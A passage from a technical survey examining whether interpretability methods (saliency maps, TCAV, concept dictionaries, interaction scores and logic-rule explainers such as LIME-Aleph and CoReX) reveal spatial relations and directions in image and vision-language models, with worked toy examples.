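The gain in accuracy could also have little to do with the relation. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations. It compared how strongly each model supported its answer when given the photograph, only the text, or a blank picture. Between 12.73% and 26.25% of the answers were correct even though the photograph added little or no support, so a saliency map would have little or no relational evidence to show for them. Many of the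 other correct answers did depend on the photograph. When the researchers swapped the photographs for others from the same set, the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the image fell by 21 to 48 percentage points.

Accuracy and alignment are still somewhat related. In the earlier version, keeping the 70% of COCO-Pairs images with the lowest directional error under Transformer Attribution raised the model's accuracy from 41.3% to 47.6%, compared with 41.9% for a random selection. The developers claim only that the two don't reliably improve together, and they describe their training runs as small.

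They also limit their conclusions to the maps. A weak directional signal in a map doesn't mean that the model lacks one, since the model may represent direction in a form that no attribution method shows.

### Would newer models do better?

The two models in these experiments, Qwen2-VL-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, both date from 2024, and newer VLMs are much better at simple spatial questions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a sample of 96 questions from WhatsUp, a test of spatial prepositions, with two possible answers each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the direct successor to CREG's main model and about the same size, got all 96 right, as did GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These questions are easier than the four-way choice on COCO-Pairs, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that CREG could now be run on models that rarely fail at the task, which would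 remove the worry that the maps show no direction because the model doesn't know the answer.

The directional error might well be lower for VLMs that read the image and question together, even if their maps show no more about relations. Kang and colleagues report that attribution maps for these models concentrate on the regions relevant to the question, whereas maps for models that process the two separately are diffuse. Greater concentration on the target is enough to lower the error.

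Most of the methods in the comparison need access to a model's gradients or attention weights, which companies don't provide for closed models. RISE needs only the model's scores for the four answers when parts of the image are hidden, and the developers found it competitive on some of the sets. If a company's interface returns those scores, someone could use RISE to repeat the relation-change test on a current model. If the maps for "left" and "right" again came out the same, correlated gradients between the answer scores couldn't be the reason, because RISE doesn't use gradients.

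## Whether concept-based explanations pick up relations and directions

A concept-based explanation can include a relation or a direction only if every step from the picture to the named concept preserves that information. Some methods lose it when they cut the picture into pieces, and others lose it when they average over positions. TCAV, which learns a concept from examples the user chooses, can preserve it, and does so on the two-block pictures, where masking fails.

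### Methods that cut the picture up

ACE finds candidate concepts without needing a list of concept names. It enlarges each segment of a picture to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network, and groups segments that produce similar activations.

Cutting an image into segments discards the relations between them. An image with a cup to the left of another object produces the same two segments as one with the cup to the right, so grouping the segments cannot recover which object was where. A coarse segment containing both objects would keep their order. Enlarging the segments also removes their original size and position, which could have served as clues to distance.

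ACE is more likely to pick up a direction than a relation, because a segment containing a dog's head also shows which way the head faces. ACE will put left-facing and right-facing heads into separate groups if the network's activations for them differ enough. A network trained on mirrored photographs may have similar activations for both, in which case ACE will put them in one group that a person would call "dog head". ACE found no gaze direction in the ambiguous animals, but that could be because the classifier doesn't distinguish gaze directions.

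CRAFT, a later method, uses rectangular crops and breaks their activations down into sums of a few patterns. A rectangle can contain two neighbouring objects in their original arrangement, so cropping this way loses less spatial information. Objects that are far apart still end up in different crops.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) lists, in words, attributes that distinguish a class, such as "floppy ears", and uses a segmentation model to find them in pictures. It builds a concept activation vector (CAV) for each attribute from the segments, then averages the CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel. To measure an attribute's importance, it blanks out the attribute's region and records how far the class probability falls.

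The concept "head faces left" would be hard to capture at nearly every step. It rarely distinguishes one class from another, so it is unlikely to be listed. The segmentation model would return the whole head, and blanking out the head removes its colour and shape along with its direction. After the averaging, the CAV can represent the direction only if the network has channels that respond differently to left-facing and right-facing heads.

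### One map per channel

Concept Relevance Propagation makes a separate map for each channel without cutting up the image. To find out what a channel stands for, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which that channel mattered most to the output. A person then looks at these pictures and names the channel.

One of their channels, in a late layer of the network VGG-16, has a relational name, "animal on branch". It contributed to the label "bee eater" for a photograph of a colourful bird. They traced its relevance back to channels in lower layers for horizontal wood, knobby brown surfaces and colourful feathers.

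The word "on" in the channel's name is doubtful. A channel that only adds up evidence for feathers and for horizontal wood would respond to much the same photographs, because birds usually sit on branches and seldom hang beneath them. Moving the bird below the branch would show whether the channel responds to the relation or only to the two parts. The horizontal wood is better evidence that the channel preserves orientation, although one would also want to see its response to an upright branch.

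Even if green is left of blue in every picture collected for a channel, the reader would also need pictures with the blocks swapped, to check that the channel does not respond to them. A collection of the most relevant pictures leaves those out. CoReX, which builds on Concept Relevance Propagation, learns rules about how such concepts are arranged.

### Learning a concept from chosen examples

In TCAV, short for "testing with CAVs", the user defines the concept by supplying pictures of it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe experiments with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. Write a(x) for the activations of one layer on picture x. A linear classifier learns to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it:

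v · a(x) + b > 0 if x shows the concept, and ≤ 0 if it does not

The vector v is the CAV. Now write h for the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations into the score for a class. The sensitivity of the class to the concept in picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the class score rises when the activations move slightly along the concept vector v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even two random sets of pictures yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random negatives, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

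These formulas don't restrict the concept to a part or a texture. The user can also contrast two concepts, such as "dotted" and "striped", or two arrangements of the same objects, instead of using random negatives. Kim and colleagues keep the activations at each position as separate numbers, so the arrangement is still available to the classifier.

The row of four cells shows that this can work. Let the activations be the amounts of green and blue in each cell. The positive examples are the six pictures with the green block left of the blue one, and the negatives are the six with the blocks the other way round. A simple way to get a CAV is to subtract the average of the negatives from the average of the positives. Apart from scale, the result is:

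| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Blue | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In the presence model, all eight gradients are 1, so the weights cancel and S = 0. In the order model, with green in cell 2 and blue in cell 3, the gradient is 1 for green in cells 1 and 2 and for blue in cells 3 and 4, so S = 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. S is at least 6 in all six pictures. The CAV therefore distinguishes two models for which every masking method gives the same map. The information about order comes from the examples used to build the CAV, much as it comes from the edit in a rearrangement test.

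The examples can also bring in something unwanted. Take a third model that requires a blue block anywhere and a green block in the left half:

screen half = (g₁ + g₂)(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)

It ignores the order of the blocks, yet S = 4 in every picture, because green is in the left half more often in the positive examples than in the negatives. Using only pictures with both blocks in the same half removes this clue. The weights become 1, −1, 1, −1 for green and the reverse for blue, and the sensitivities on such pictures are:

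| Examples used for the CAV | Presence model | Screen-half model | Order model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrangements | 0 | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Both blocks in the same half | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The two rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

Averaging each colour over the four cells would have made the positives and negatives identical, because every picture would then have the same average amount of green and of blue. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports a similar loss in real models. Probes for the spatial relationship between an active and an inactive blinker stayed near chance on activations averaged over the vision encoder's output. Probes for spatial properties did much better when the activations were pooled by region, and were almost perfect at short distances.

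### CAVs that depend on location

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested trained networks on pictures of simple shapes whose colours, textures and positions they controlled. Some classes depended on location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from chance.

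They also give a way to see which parts of the picture a CAV depends on. For a convolutional layer, one can put the CAV back into the shape of the layer's grid, with d channels at each position, and compute

size at row i, column j = √(Σ_d v²ᵢⱼ_d)

When the examples had stripes only on the left, the large values were also on the left. When the stripes could be anywhere, the values were evenly spread on average.

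"On the left of the picture" is a location, not a relation between objects or a direction in which something points. The experiment still shows that a CAV can hold spatial information and that TCAV can detect a class's dependence on it. This also means that location can get into a CAV that someone intended for another purpose.

### Designing a vector for "looks left"

Random photographs would make poor negative examples for a CAV meant to test whether a classifier's score for "dog" depends on the dog looking left. They differ from pictures of left-looking dogs in many ways, so the CAV might represent "dog's head in profile" instead. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negatives mattered a great deal for medical concepts in photographs of skin. The classifiers behind the CAVs were 50–65% accurate with random negatives and 60–75% accurate with pictures that lacked the concept.

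Mirrored pictures make better negatives. Start with n photographs, half of them of dogs looking left, and mirror them all. The left-looking version of each photograph is a positive example and the right-looking version a negative one. With the subtraction method, the CAV is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(left-looking version of i) − a(right-looking version of i)]

The breed and coat colour are the same in both versions, so they mostly cancel. Mirroring half of each set stops the classifier from using reversed lettering as a clue.

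However, mirroring also tends to move the head to the other half of the picture, because a dog that faces left usually has its head at the left end of its body. The CAV could then represent "head in the left half", as in the example with the blocks. Cropping the photographs so that heads appear equally often on the left and on the right in both sets would prevent this. Mirroring also reverses the direction of the body and the eyes. Isolating head direction requires photographs of dogs looking back over their shoulders, and isolating gaze requires photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions.

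A quick way to check a CAV is to sort new pictures by how similar their activations are to it, as Kim and colleagues did. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. If a "looks left" CAV ranks right-looking heads in the left half of the picture above left-looking heads in the right half, it is tracking the head's position more than the direction of its gaze.

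Even a well-chosen set of examples can't separate properties that always occurred together in the classifier's training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The CAV for "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly and probably did not use colour. They call this entanglement. Similarly, if nearly all the dogs in a training set had their heads and bodies pointing the same way, the network may not learn to represent the two directions separately.

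### When a readable direction has no effect

Suppose a layer has one unit L for heads that face left and one unit R for heads that face right, and the score for "dog" is L + R. The activations (L, R) are (1, 0) for a left-facing dog and (0, 1) for a right-facing one, so a classifier can read the direction without error. The CAV is (1, −1) and the gradient of the score is (1, 1). Their product is

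S = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The direction is perfectly readable and has no effect on the class.

Zero is not positive, so the TCAV score here would be 0, which normally means that the concept counts against the class. In a real network, the sensitivities would be tiny numbers whose signs could change from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that this problem affects the method generally. The variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the TCAV score may stay unstable because sensitivities near zero keep changing sign. They recommend averaging over many runs with a modest number of examples each. For "looks left", it would also help to report the size of S, since a consistently positive but negligible effect gives a TCAV score of 1.

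TCAV can also miss a head direction that does affect the class score. Let u be 1 if the head faces left and −1 if it faces right, let w be the same for the body, and suppose the class score includes the product uw, so it is higher when head and body agree. The sensitivity to u is then w. If half the bodies in the class face each way, the sensitivity is positive for half the images, so the TCAV score is 0.5 and the significance test would find no effect, although turning any one of the heads would change the class score. Computing the TCAV score separately for left-facing and right-facing bodies would reveal the dependence.

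A CAV's apparent influence on a class can also depend on the layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the CAV for a cross shape had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though the shape could be detected from either layer with over 93% accuracy. A "looks left" result from a single layer therefore needs to be confirmed in other layers and with pictures in which the head's direction changes.

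### Left- and right-facing heads in an older network

Some of the best evidence that networks contain directional concepts comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined single units in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Some of these units form families of curve detectors, in which each unit responds to the same curve at a different angle. As a picture was slowly rotated, one unit stopped responding and the next in the family started, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. The units responded the same way to artificial curves, and weights set by hand reproduced much of their behaviour.

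The network also processes dogs' heads by direction. A short summary of the essay *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* describes one path for heads that face left and another for heads that face right, which later combine into a detector for heads in any pose. This is close to the L + R example. Olah's slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, report that without the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is evidence that the network uses direction, not just that direction can be read from it, though the slides give no numbers for the size of the effect.

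It may seem odd that a network can use direction on the way to a label that doesn't depend on direction. In the L + R example, different tests on a right-facing dog give these results:

| Test | "Dog" score |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| Turn the head to face left | 1 |
| Switch off the unit for right-facing heads | 0 |

"Dog, because of a right-facing dog's head" would accurately describe how this network reached its answer, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that a left-facing dog would have got a different label. A rearrangement test shows whether the label would change, while switching off a unit shows how the network reached its answer.

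Labeling a unit with a concept can also leave out the direction it detects. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit whose activity matched the label "cat" better than any other label, but which appears to detect whiskers that point left. The list of labels presumably had no entry for left-pointing whiskers.

### Dictionaries of tilt, depth and position

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of names or example pictures. It learns a dictionary D of vectors and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them,

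a ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

where most of the z's are zero. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one with 32,000 units on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. At most about eight units are active for each patch, and together they account for over 88% of the variation in the activations.

Three of these units are active across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. Some units also form pairs with almost exactly opposite vectors, and Fel and colleagues give "left vs right" as an example. Whether "the cup is left of the bottle" depends partly on the position of each patch, but a unit that marks the left side of the picture doesn't compare two objects.

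The evidence on depth includes an experiment as well as example pictures. Fel and colleagues edited images to weaken particular clues, for instance by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the units most useful for estimating depth responded. The units fell into three main groups, which respond to converging lines, shadows and changes in fine detail. "In front of" is a relation in depth, so a model with such units has some of what it needs to represent that relation.

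Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single dictionary on three vision models at once so that they could look for units active in only one model. The units specific to DINOv2 include some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, one for scenes tilted to the left and another for scenes tilted to the right. The tilt units come close to a directional concept, but the evidence for them consists of pictures that activate them strongly, and those pictures may share other properties. Rotating one photograph step by step, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, would be a better test.

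### Units that light up away from the object

Researchers usually show what a dictionary unit stands for by highlighting the patches where it is active. Fel and colleagues found units for which these highlights are badly misleading. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important units was active almost everywhere *except* on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" units.

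A reader who sees the grass around a rabbit light up will probably conclude that the classifier relies on grass. But the unit goes silent when the rabbit is removed. An idealised row of four patches shows the difference from a real background unit:

| | Grass | Rabbit | Grass | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Elsewhere" unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Background unit, rabbit replaced by grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
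| "Elsewhere" unit, rabbit replaced by grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the rabbit in place, the two units have identical maps. This can happen because each patch in a transformer takes in information from all the others, so the activations at a patch of grass can encode that a rabbit is nearby. A unit can therefore be active in one place while responding to something in another. Fel and colleagues made a second map for each unit by masking parts of the picture to see which part its activation depended on, and that map highlighted the animal.

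Fel and colleagues interpret the "Elsewhere" units as a kind of spatial logic: "not the object, but the object exists". If that is right, the concept is relational, since it links a patch to an object somewhere else. Another possibility is that the network stores information about the whole picture in patches with little content of their own. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, describe such patches in CLIP, another widely used image encoder. They shifted the crop of a picture by one patch and compared the attention that the same patches received. In one version of CLIP, the attention on these unusual patches moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for the rest. The DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied has four extra tokens intended for global information, which makes this explanation less likely for "Elsewhere" units but doesn't rule it out.

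Ro and colleagues applied the same shift to CLIP's dictionary units. Most units stayed active in the same place, but some became active elsewhere, even though the shared part of the picture was identical. The location of such a unit's highlighted region is little help in working out what the unit represents. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) likewise warns that showing the most active patches works only for units that respond to something local.

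Units for relations are likely to be mislabeled if they are named after the region they highlight. A unit for "cup left of bottle" might be active on the cup, the bottle, the table between them or all three, and a reader who went by the highlighted region might call the unit "table".

### How well dictionary units match human concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, offer a way to check names that doesn't depend on looking at highlighted patches. They first find the units, up to three per concept, whose activity best matches human labels such as "spotted breast". They then show the model pairs of pictures that differ only in one property. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the units for "spotted" should switch on and the units for "solid" should switch off. The score is

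(average change in the units for the added property) − (average change in the units for the removed property)

This measure is 2 for perfect units and was close to zero, as expected, for untrained dictionaries and random activations. More familiar measures of interpretability often did not distinguish trained dictionaries from untrained ones.

Trained dictionaries partly passed the test, but all of them matched the labels clearly less well than simple probes trained on the same activations. The model contained information about the birds that no small group of units captured. As dictionaries of one common design grew larger, they at first matched the labels more closely but responded less reliably to the edited pictures, which suggests that some of the matches were coincidental.

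These tests cover only colours, shapes, patterns and the presence of an object. The method would suit directions just as well, using pairs of pictures that differ only in which way the bird's head is turned. Klotz and colleagues also used one set of activations per image, but detecting a relation may require activations from the separate patches.

A standard sparse autoencoder processes each patch in isolation, so it can have a unit for "cup left of bottle" only if the model has encoded that relation in the activations of a single patch. Failing to find a unit for a relation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that treating patches as independent also breaks up ordinary concepts such as grass or a staircase. A version that takes neighbouring patches into account recovered known concepts better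 in 288 of 300 artificial settings. This should help with concepts that cover a connected region, but it may not help with relations between separate objects.

### Can concept-based methods find gaze direction?

A method like ACE can't pick up relations between segments, because it discards their arrangement before it extracts concepts. It can't find "the dog looks at the ball", for example, unless the dog and the ball are in the same segment. TCAV can test for a direction, such as gaze, if the user supplies pictures that isolate it. But the user has to think of gaze first, because TCAV only tests concepts that the user supplies.

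It has not been shown that learned dictionaries contain units for head or gaze direction. A unit for head direction would not be surprising, since networks have units for left-facing heads and dictionaries have units for tilt, depth and position. But the dictionary studies by Fel, Thasarathan and Klotz and their colleagues don't report a test for one. It would be even harder to establish that a unit responds to gaze rather than head direction.

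*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of construction sites, tests whether single units in sparse autoencoders carry the relation between a worker and an excavator. The researchers trained the autoencoders on several layers of a VLM, ranked the units by how well each separated pictures with the relation from pictures without it, then evaluated them on other pictures. They ranked the units by AUROC, the chance that a unit is more active on a random picture with the relation than on a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

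The second set of pictures is essential when the dictionary is large. If someone compared 100 left-looking and 100 right-looking animals using 32,000 independent units that had nothing to do with gaze, the best unit would still reach an AUROC of about 0.67 by chance. To count as detecting gaze, a unit that kept its score on new pictures would also have to respond when only the eyes turn and the head and its position stay fixed. Switching the unit off would show whether the model's answer depends on it.

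## Explanations that state the relation: interaction scores and logic rules

Some explanation methods cover more than one region or concept at a time. An interaction score measures the joint effect of two regions, and a logic rule states a relation between them, such as "green is left of blue". Interaction scores usually come from masking regions, which doesn't reveal their order. A rule can specify the order, but it may match all of a network's answers and still describe something the network doesn't compute.

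### Scoring a pair of regions

Write v(∅) for the model's output with everything hidden, v(A) for the output with only region A visible, and v(AB) for the output with both A and B visible. The interaction score of A and B is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

This is the effect of showing both regions, minus the effect of showing each one alone. A positive score means that the regions do more together than separately, and a negative score means that they partly duplicate each other. Three simple models of a cup and a bottle show the difference:

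| Model outputs 1 if it sees | v(∅) | v(cup) | v(bottle) | v(both) | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both, with ½ for each object separately | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| either object | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Shapley values are ½ for the cup and ½ for the bottle in all three cases, so the interaction score adds real information.

The interaction score shows that the two blocks matter jointly, but not which relation between them matters, if any. The presence model and the order model give the same outputs for every masked version of the two-block picture, so both have a score of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A model could have this score because it responds to the blocks' order, because it responds to their being in the same row, or because it requires only one of each.

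### Pairs of words and image patches

Some recent work applies interaction scores to CLIP, which encodes an image and a caption separately and then scores how well they match. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, use the formula above with the whole image as A and the whole caption as B. A black image stands in for the hidden image and blank padding for the hidden caption. They then split the total into one score for every pair of an image feature i and a caption feature j:

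score of (i, j) = (a − a′)ᵢ × (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) × (b − b′)ⱼ

Here a is the image, a′ the black image, b the caption and b′ the padding. Jᵃₖᵢ is the average rate at which the k-th number in the image's encoding changes with feature i as the image fades in from black, much as in Integrated Gradients. Jᵇₖⱼ is the corresponding rate for the caption. The split is possible because CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and combines them only in the last step, by multiplying their encodings number by number and adding up the results.

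With these scores, a user can select the word "dog" and see which image patches CLIP matched to it. In pictures with two different objects, the score between an object's name and its own region was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between its name and the other object's region was negative in 65.6%, so a mismatch often lowers CLIP's score for the caption. When the researchers replaced an object in the caption with a plausible wrong one, the score between that word and the object's region fell in 95.2% of pairs from the COCO photo collection and 74.1% of pairs from a second, automatically generated set. About half of the clear failures involved objects that usually appear together, such as those in a bathroom.

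Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use masking instead. They hide random selections of patches and words, and fit the formula

e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

to CLIP's outputs, where the first sum covers the visible patches and words and the second covers the visible pairs. A setting p fixes the chance that each item stays visible. Raising it keeps the inputs closer to normal pictures and captions. The formula is LIME's with pairs added, and it makes for a long explanation. A picture of 196 patches and a caption of 30 words or word parts have 25,425 pairs between them.

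They tested the method on images made by joining four pictures, with a caption that named one to four of the objects. The measure is the share of the total score that has the right sign, positive between a word and its own object and negative elsewhere, and random scores get 0.25:

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (no pairs) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
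| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The Shapley values do badly because they give each patch a single number, which can't show whether a patch supports "dog" or "ship". Pair scores can also expose an odd reason for a match. In one example, the strongest interaction linked the text "doll" to a patch with the printed word "dollar".

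All of these tests check which object a word refers to, and none changes a relation. A relation in a caption involves at least three things (the cup, the bottle and the word "left"), but Baniecki and colleagues don't score groups larger than pairs. Scores for triples would still come from hiding parts of the input, and hiding "left" is not the same as changing it to "right".

Captions make a rearrangement test unusually easy. "The cup is left of the bottle" and "the bottle is left of the cup" contain the same words, and the image stays unchanged, so there are no editing artifacts to affect the result. If CLIP gives both captions the same score, word order did not affect the score, and no explanation should claim that it did. Moeller and colleagues generated some of their captions from a subject-predicate-object template, in which they could have swapped the predicate as easily as the object.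 Swapping the predicate would have been worthwhile because Baniecki and colleagues cite evidence that models built on CLIP fail on questions about directions.

### Swapping regions and learning a rule

LIME-Aleph, the method that Rabold and colleagues used on coloured squares, runs the network on pictures in which regions have swapped places. It then applies *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules, to the network's outputs.

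Inductive logic programming takes positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge (facts such as "square s1 is green" and "s1 is left of s2"), and aims to find rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The program Aleph starts with one positive example and writes the most specific rule that fits it, listing everything true of that example. It then searches for a more general rule that keeps only some of those conditions, removes the examples the new rule covers, and repeats the process with the next positive example.

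LIME-Aleph explains the network's answer for one picture as follows:

1. LIME scores the cells of a grid laid over the picture, and the method keeps the k highest.
2. It records each cell's colour and all the relations between the cells, from a list of six: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under.
3. For each relation, it swaps the two cells in the picture and works out which relations now hold.
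4. It runs the network on the new picture. If the score for the class is at least 0.8, the picture becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. The original picture is the first positive example.
5. Aleph learns a rule from the examples.

Rabold and colleagues first tried this on their network for "green left of blue". For one picture, with k = 3, the method kept the two coloured squares and a piece of background, and produced three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found a single rule that fitted all seven: the picture contains a green square to the left of a blue one. For a second picture it found a differently worded rule with the same meaning.

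A row of three cells shows why this works. The original picture is *green, blue, empty*, and three cells allow three swaps:

| Row | Presence model | Order model | First-cell model |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue, empty (original) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue, green, empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| empty, blue, green | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green, empty, blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking leaves every block in place, so it never tests the order model with green to the right of blue. Two of the three swaps put green to the right of blue, and the order model's output drops to 0. The presence model outputs 1 for every swap, so Aleph gets no negative examples and its rule doesn't need to include order. Swapping never removes a block, so it can't show that the presence model needs both the green and blue blocks. That evidence has to come from LIME's masking in the first step.

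The last column shows that Aleph can learn a relation the model doesn't use. The first-cell model outputs 1 if green is in the first cell and blue is anywhere. It doesn't use the order of the blocks, but its outputs match the order model's on these rows, so Aleph would learn "green left of blue" for it too. The row *empty, green, blue* would separate the two models, but no single swap produces it. The real experiment had the same weakness. Three cells form only three pairs to swap, so its seven examples contain at most four different pictures.

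The network's 93.47% accuracy on validation images is better evidence that it used the order. If the blocks can be anywhere, a network that used only whether green was in the left half would be right slightly more than 75% of the time.

### The tower

In a second experiment, a tower was a stack of three squares with blue at the bottom and green and cyan above it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy on validation pictures. With k = 3, LIME-Aleph produced five positive and six negative examples, and its rule classified nine of the eleven correctly (81.82%). The rule required only that the cyan square be directly on another square, so it also accepts a stack with green at the bottom and cyan on top of it, which isn't a tower. With k = 4, the rule was that cyan is above blue, which is true of every tower and of many other pictures. Rabold and colleagues call both rules too general.

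On pictures made for the experiment, the method found a single relation but missed a combination of relations. The squares in these pictures were easy to swap because they were all the same size and fitted a grid. In a photograph, a cup and a bottle differ in size and outline, so swapping them leaves gaps. Rabold and colleagues suggest cutting out regions of a standard shape, but they did not test this on photographs.

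### Faces with their parts swapped

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, used faces instead of coloured squares and explained the whole network with a rule instead of explaining single pictures. They built the Picasso dataset of faces whose eyes, nose and mouth are either in the right places or mixed up. In both classes, they pasted the parts onto a face with its own features removed, so that networks couldn't tell the classes apart by traces of editing. Three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) learned to tell proper faces from mixed-up ones with over 99% accuracy.

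To explain a network, they trained simple detectors on its activations to mark where the eyes, nose and mouth are. They took the centre of each marked area as the part's position and worked out which parts were above or to the left of others. Aleph learned from 100 pictures, 50 from each class, chosen because the network classified them with the least confidence. For VGG16, it produced the rule that a picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose.

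The *fidelity* of a rule is the share of pictures on which it gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity on 1,998 test pictures was 99.60% for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50.

The rule fits the dataset exactly, even though it leaves out one eye. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in 12 ways, and only the proper face satisfies the rule. If the nose has something above it and the mouth below it, the nose must be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, which leaves the top two places for the eyes.

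That is also why the high fidelity doesn't show that the network uses the relation in the rule. Any network that is over 99% accurate will agree over 99% of the time with any correct description of the two classes, however it works. A network that checked for a mouth near the bottom of the picture and a nose near the middle, without comparing the two, would agree with "nose above mouth" on all 12 arrangements. Moving the whole face up or down in the frame would help to distinguish this network from one that does compare them, because it changes where the parts are in the picture but keeps the relations between them. Rabold and colleagues raise a related concern, that the parts they chose may not be the features the network relies on.

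### CoReX

CoReX, which Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, introduced, doesn't need someone to choose the parts beforehand. It treats each channel in a network's last convolutional layer as a concept and uses Concept Relevance Propagation to find where in the picture that channel mattered. Channels with little relevance drop out. CoReX draws an outline around each remaining region and compares the outlines, using a fixed list of relations:

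- left of, right of, above and below, judged by the centres of the regions
- eight compass directions, such as "bottom right of"
- touching, overlapping, containing and the like
- closeness, and lying between two other regions

Each fact also records whether the concept counted for or against the class. Aleph then learns rules that separate the pictures the network put in the class from the rest. The paper's example is "teapot, if the spout is right of the handle". This rule covers only teapots that point right, so a full explanation needs several rules.

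People supply the concept names. The rules that Aleph learned for faces identify concepts by number, as in "face, if concept 357 is above concept 407", so someone has to look at the relevant regions to decide whether 357 is an eye. That rule covered more training pictures than any other, but only 44. The single rule from 2021 was far easier to read because it started from named parts.

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on the Picasso faces, on photographs of women and men, on teapots and vases, and on healthy and cancerous tissue. Fidelity was between 0.986 and 1.000. They also masked channels in the network and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. First they masked only the irrelevant channels, and then also the ones that appear in the rules:

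| Pictures | Fidelity | Concepts in the rules | F1, irrelevant channels masked | F1, rule concepts masked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training | 0.986 | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso faces, test | 0.998 | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women or men, test | 0.998 | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training | 0.997 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tissue, test | 0.998 | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

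### What the masking experiment tests

For the Picasso faces, masking 44 of the network's 512 channels made it useless, so at least some of those channels matter. The experiment doesn't compare them with 44 other channels of similar relevance, so it doesn't show whether the rules had picked out special ones. For teapots and tissue, the network did just as well without any of the concepts in its supposed explanation.

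Finzel and colleagues conclude that the spatial arrangement in the rules also contributes to the network's performance. The experiment can't show this, because masking a channel removes a concept wherever it is in the picture. Switching off the channel for "green" would make both the presence model and the order model go from 1 to 0. CoReX lets a user forbid a relation, but this changes only the rules, not the network.

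The Picasso network probably uses the arrangement of parts, or at least their positions, because the two classes contain the same parts and it couldn't tell them apart otherwise. We can infer this from the dataset's design and the network's accuracy, without CoReX.

### Rules that fit without describing the network

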